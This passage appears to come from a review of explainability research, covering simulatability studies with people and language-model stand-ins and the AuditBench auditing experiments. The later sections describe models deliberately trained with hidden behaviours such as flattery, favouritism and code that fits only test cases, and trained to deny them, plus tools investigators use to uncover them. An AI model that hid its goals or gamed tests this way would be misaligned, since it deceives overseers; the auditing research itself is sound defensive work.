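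After people read an explanation, their confidence in their predictions rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy barely improved. In Hase and Bansal's study, people's ratings of an explanation were also a poor guide to whether it had helped them.

The type of alteration made far more difference than the explanation did. In the full set of questions, the model's answer stayed the same after about 60% to 65% of the contextualisations, substitutions and scalar adjustments, but after only about half of the other changes. Always repeating the original answer would therefore have worked fairly well on those three types, and would have been right about 54% of the time averaged over all seven. People did better than this, but some of their advantage may have come from general knowledge. Unlike Hase and Bansal, Hong and Roth did not balance the items between right and wrong model answers,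 so a person who knew the facts could often match GPT-4's answers.

The participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when its details determine the answer to the next question. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used that to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Another participant abandoned a correct prediction because of an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a detail that sounded relevant but didn't determine the next answer.

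The instructions may have made the explanations less useful. They described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but the explanation on the sample screen is for GPT-4's original answer, that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars can't replace bowling pins. It concludes that the answer is no. The follow-up question supposes that the Oscars have the size, shape and weight of pins. A participant who took the instructions literally would copy the "no" from the explanation, even though it answers the original question.

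#### Why did language models seem to gain more?

Hong and Roth also gave the test to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points on average for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, and by about 15 for GPT-4.1. Unlike the human participants, however, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

Most of the judges' gain came from declining less often. On the follow-ups that GPT-4 wrote, with its step-by-step reasoning as the explanation, the weaker judge guessed 56.6% of the time without the explanation and 91.4% with it. The accuracy of those guesses rose from 84.3% to 88.2%. Its overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, mainly because it answered more questions. If it had flipped a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. The same correction reduces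 the stronger judge's gain on these questions from 15 points to about seven.

Even a seven-point gain is larger than the one point that people gained on follow-ups by GPT-4. The judges were also much more accurate on these questions to begin with. Across all the questions that people answered, the judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time in both phases, while random guesses would match half the time. On this evidence, we can infer little from a language model's score about what a person would have predicted.

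### Can a language model take the participant's place?

Researchers have a financial reason to use language models in place of human participants. The hotel-review experiment cost about $4,000. *ConSim*, a framework Poché and colleagues published in 2025, ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini as the participant for about $7.

The researchers wanted to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier by the patterns in its internal activations. A program splits the activations into concepts, describes each one, for example by the words that activate it most strongly, and scores how much it counts towards each class. In a task that sorts biographies by profession, one concept might be described by the words "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" and count towards "dentist".

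The stand-in first reads a description of the task, sometimes with the main concepts for each class. It then sees examples with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output on new texts, without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a stand-in that always gave the correct label would match the classifier about 50% of the time.

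Explanations made no clear difference when GPT-4o-mini, the stand-in for people, could see the real class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. They acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank the explanation methods in the same order as the model did.

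#### How can a stand-in succeed without the explanation?

A year later, an overlapping team followed up on the suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the test on six datasets with four newer models as stand-ins: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried LIME scores and written reasons as well as concepts. One baseline prompt contained only the task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour.

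With that bare prompt, stand-ins still scored above 70% on several datasets. Since perfect labelling would earn only 50%, a score of 70% means the stand-in reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any. A simpler explanation than insight into the classifier is that the same texts mislead both models. For example, either could mislabel a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's.

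For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, concept explanations generally added one to three points over the matching prompt without explanations. Written reasons did not reliably help any of the three, and LIME scores helped only Qwen. Llama did worse with most of the explanations than without them.

The content of the explanation hardly seemed to matter. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its main concept for "dentist" with words about scholarship and professors, which counted against the class, while another used words about dentistry and teeth, which counted towards it. The second description is more informative, but stand-ins averaged 71.2% with either method.

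The shortcut is clearest in the film reviews. When the prompt contained no examples, every stand-in gave the correct sentiment for more than 90% of the reviews. Across all the prompts, however, they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53%, about what they would score by ignoring the classifier. Telling the stand-in to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree" generally lowered the scores across the datasets.

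Hiding the class names creates a different problem. Poché and colleagues invented a deliberately useless explanation in which each concept is just the name of a class. An example is that the classifier chose Class_0 because of the concept "surgeon", which only reveals to the stand-in what Class_0 means. With hidden names, this explanation scored 2.2 points above the best real method they tested and 13.8 above no explanation. With visible names, it added only 0.2 points.

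Stand-ins may still sometimes use explanations. Gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the stand-in couldn't easily work out the label without an explanation. The stand-ins were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and Poché and colleagues ran them without extended reasoning. Larger models might behave differently.

#### What would this do to an automated test of probing?

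Researchers could easily let a language model, standing in for a person, edit texts and query a classifier before the test. If it then scored 70%, they could not tell whether probing had helped unless they also tested a model that had made no queries. If the model was solving the task from its own knowledge, its scores would be about the same with or without probing and with or without explanations, so both would look useless.

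Hiding the class names would bias such a test in favour of probing. A stand-in could submit an obvious biography of a surgeon, see "Class_0", and learn what the label means from a single query. Its score would rise sharply, as it did with the useless explanation, even though it had learned nothing about how the classifier makes decisions. It would be fairer to tell every group what the labels mean and draw most of the test items from the classifier's mistakes. Poché and colleagues recommend using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, several stand-ins, and more of the classifier's mistakes.

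Even a well-designed test would measure how well a language model probes a classifier, rather than how well people do. People choose queries poorly and forget the answers, whereas a language model can keep a few hundred inputs and outputs in its prompt. It could therefore be used, like a linear student fitted to the same inputs, to check whether a hotel-review participant's queries held enough information to predict BERT's outputs.

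### Do interpretability tools add anything to asking questions?

Automated investigators offer another way to compare cells C and D. An investigator is a language model that questions a second model, and some investigators also get tools for examining the second model's internals. The outcome is whether the investigator finds a behaviour that researchers have planted, so the right answer is known. Unlike simulation accuracy, this tests whether the investigator can discover one important fact about a model.

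In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or being sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models, and trained every model not to admit its behaviour when asked.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in most conditions. After a fixed amount of work, it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each condition, for a total of 896 runs per condition.

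With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, another language model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the replies. The largest gains therefore came from better querying, without any view of the model's internals. The investigator also saw more replies with these tools, since the text that tools returned did not count towards its work limit. As in the admissions experiment, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better inputs and how much from more of them.

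The interpretability tools worked in several ways. Sparse autoencoders split the model's activations into features with readable labels, and activation oracles are models trained to describe activations in words. The logit lens shows which words the model is leaning towards partway through its calculation. Two steering tools changed the activations, one of them to make the model more honest. Their average effect depended on how the model had learned its behaviour and how strongly it had learned not to admit it:

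| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Change in success from adding an interpretability tool to chat |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

With equal numbers of models in the four groups, these changes average about zero. The honesty tool lowers that average, because investigators who had it succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. The other four tools averaged about three points better than chat overall, and about 11 points better in the first group. Activation oracles and the other steering tool did best. But no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points in the last group, where the models were hardest to investigate.

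#### Why didn't useful evidence lead to more discoveries?

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that found relevant evidence often failed to help the investigator. Sparse autoencoders did help with the model that was sceptical of regulation. For one version of that model, the investigator found the behaviour in one run out of 16 using chat alone, and in eight when the autoencoder was added. Labels about AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy, much as highlighting in Tenney and colleagues' example suggested which words to edit. With two of the prompt-writing tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 runs out of 16.

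Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The autoencoder produced a good clue, a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The honesty tool created false clues because the altered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have.

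Investigators can also end up reading instead of questioning the model. In one condition, the investigator could read summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing program, had already held with the model. Its success rate fell to 30.9%. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up leads from Petri. They found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. If people respond to ready-made material in the same way, a static explanation could leave them worse off than probing alone, even when it is true.

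One success came from a comparison like those in the hotel-review experiment. A model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the interpretability tools helped. One of the prompt-writing tools had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The investigator then changed the user's stated employer, compared the replies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

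#### Do other studies agree?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a similar comparison with a more favourable result for the tools. A GPT-5 agent could ask a limited number of questions and use tools that compared a model's activations before and after extra training. A second agent worked in almost the same way but without those tools. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent with the tools identified the subject of the extra training significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask questions.

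The tools may have done better because they could compare the model with an earlier version, and narrow training seems to change a small, readable part of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to investigate for the same reason. In contrast, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that activation oracles and similar tools have not yet clearly helped automated investigators.

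Sheshadri and colleagues point out that more capable investigators might use the tools better, so a result from Claude Haiku 4.5 may not hold for stronger models. The result also doesn't show what people would do with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used a program partly because human auditors are hard to find and can't repeat a test once they know the answer.

None of these studies compares people who query a language model freely with people who read a static explanation. Planted behaviours would make that experiment fairly simple to run. One group could chat with the model, another could read a report on it, and a third could do both, all for the same total time. Each person would then name the behaviour and predict the model's answers to new yes-or-no questions, so no one would have to predict open-ended text. Comparing the two scores would show whether people who find the behaviour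 can also predict when it will appear.
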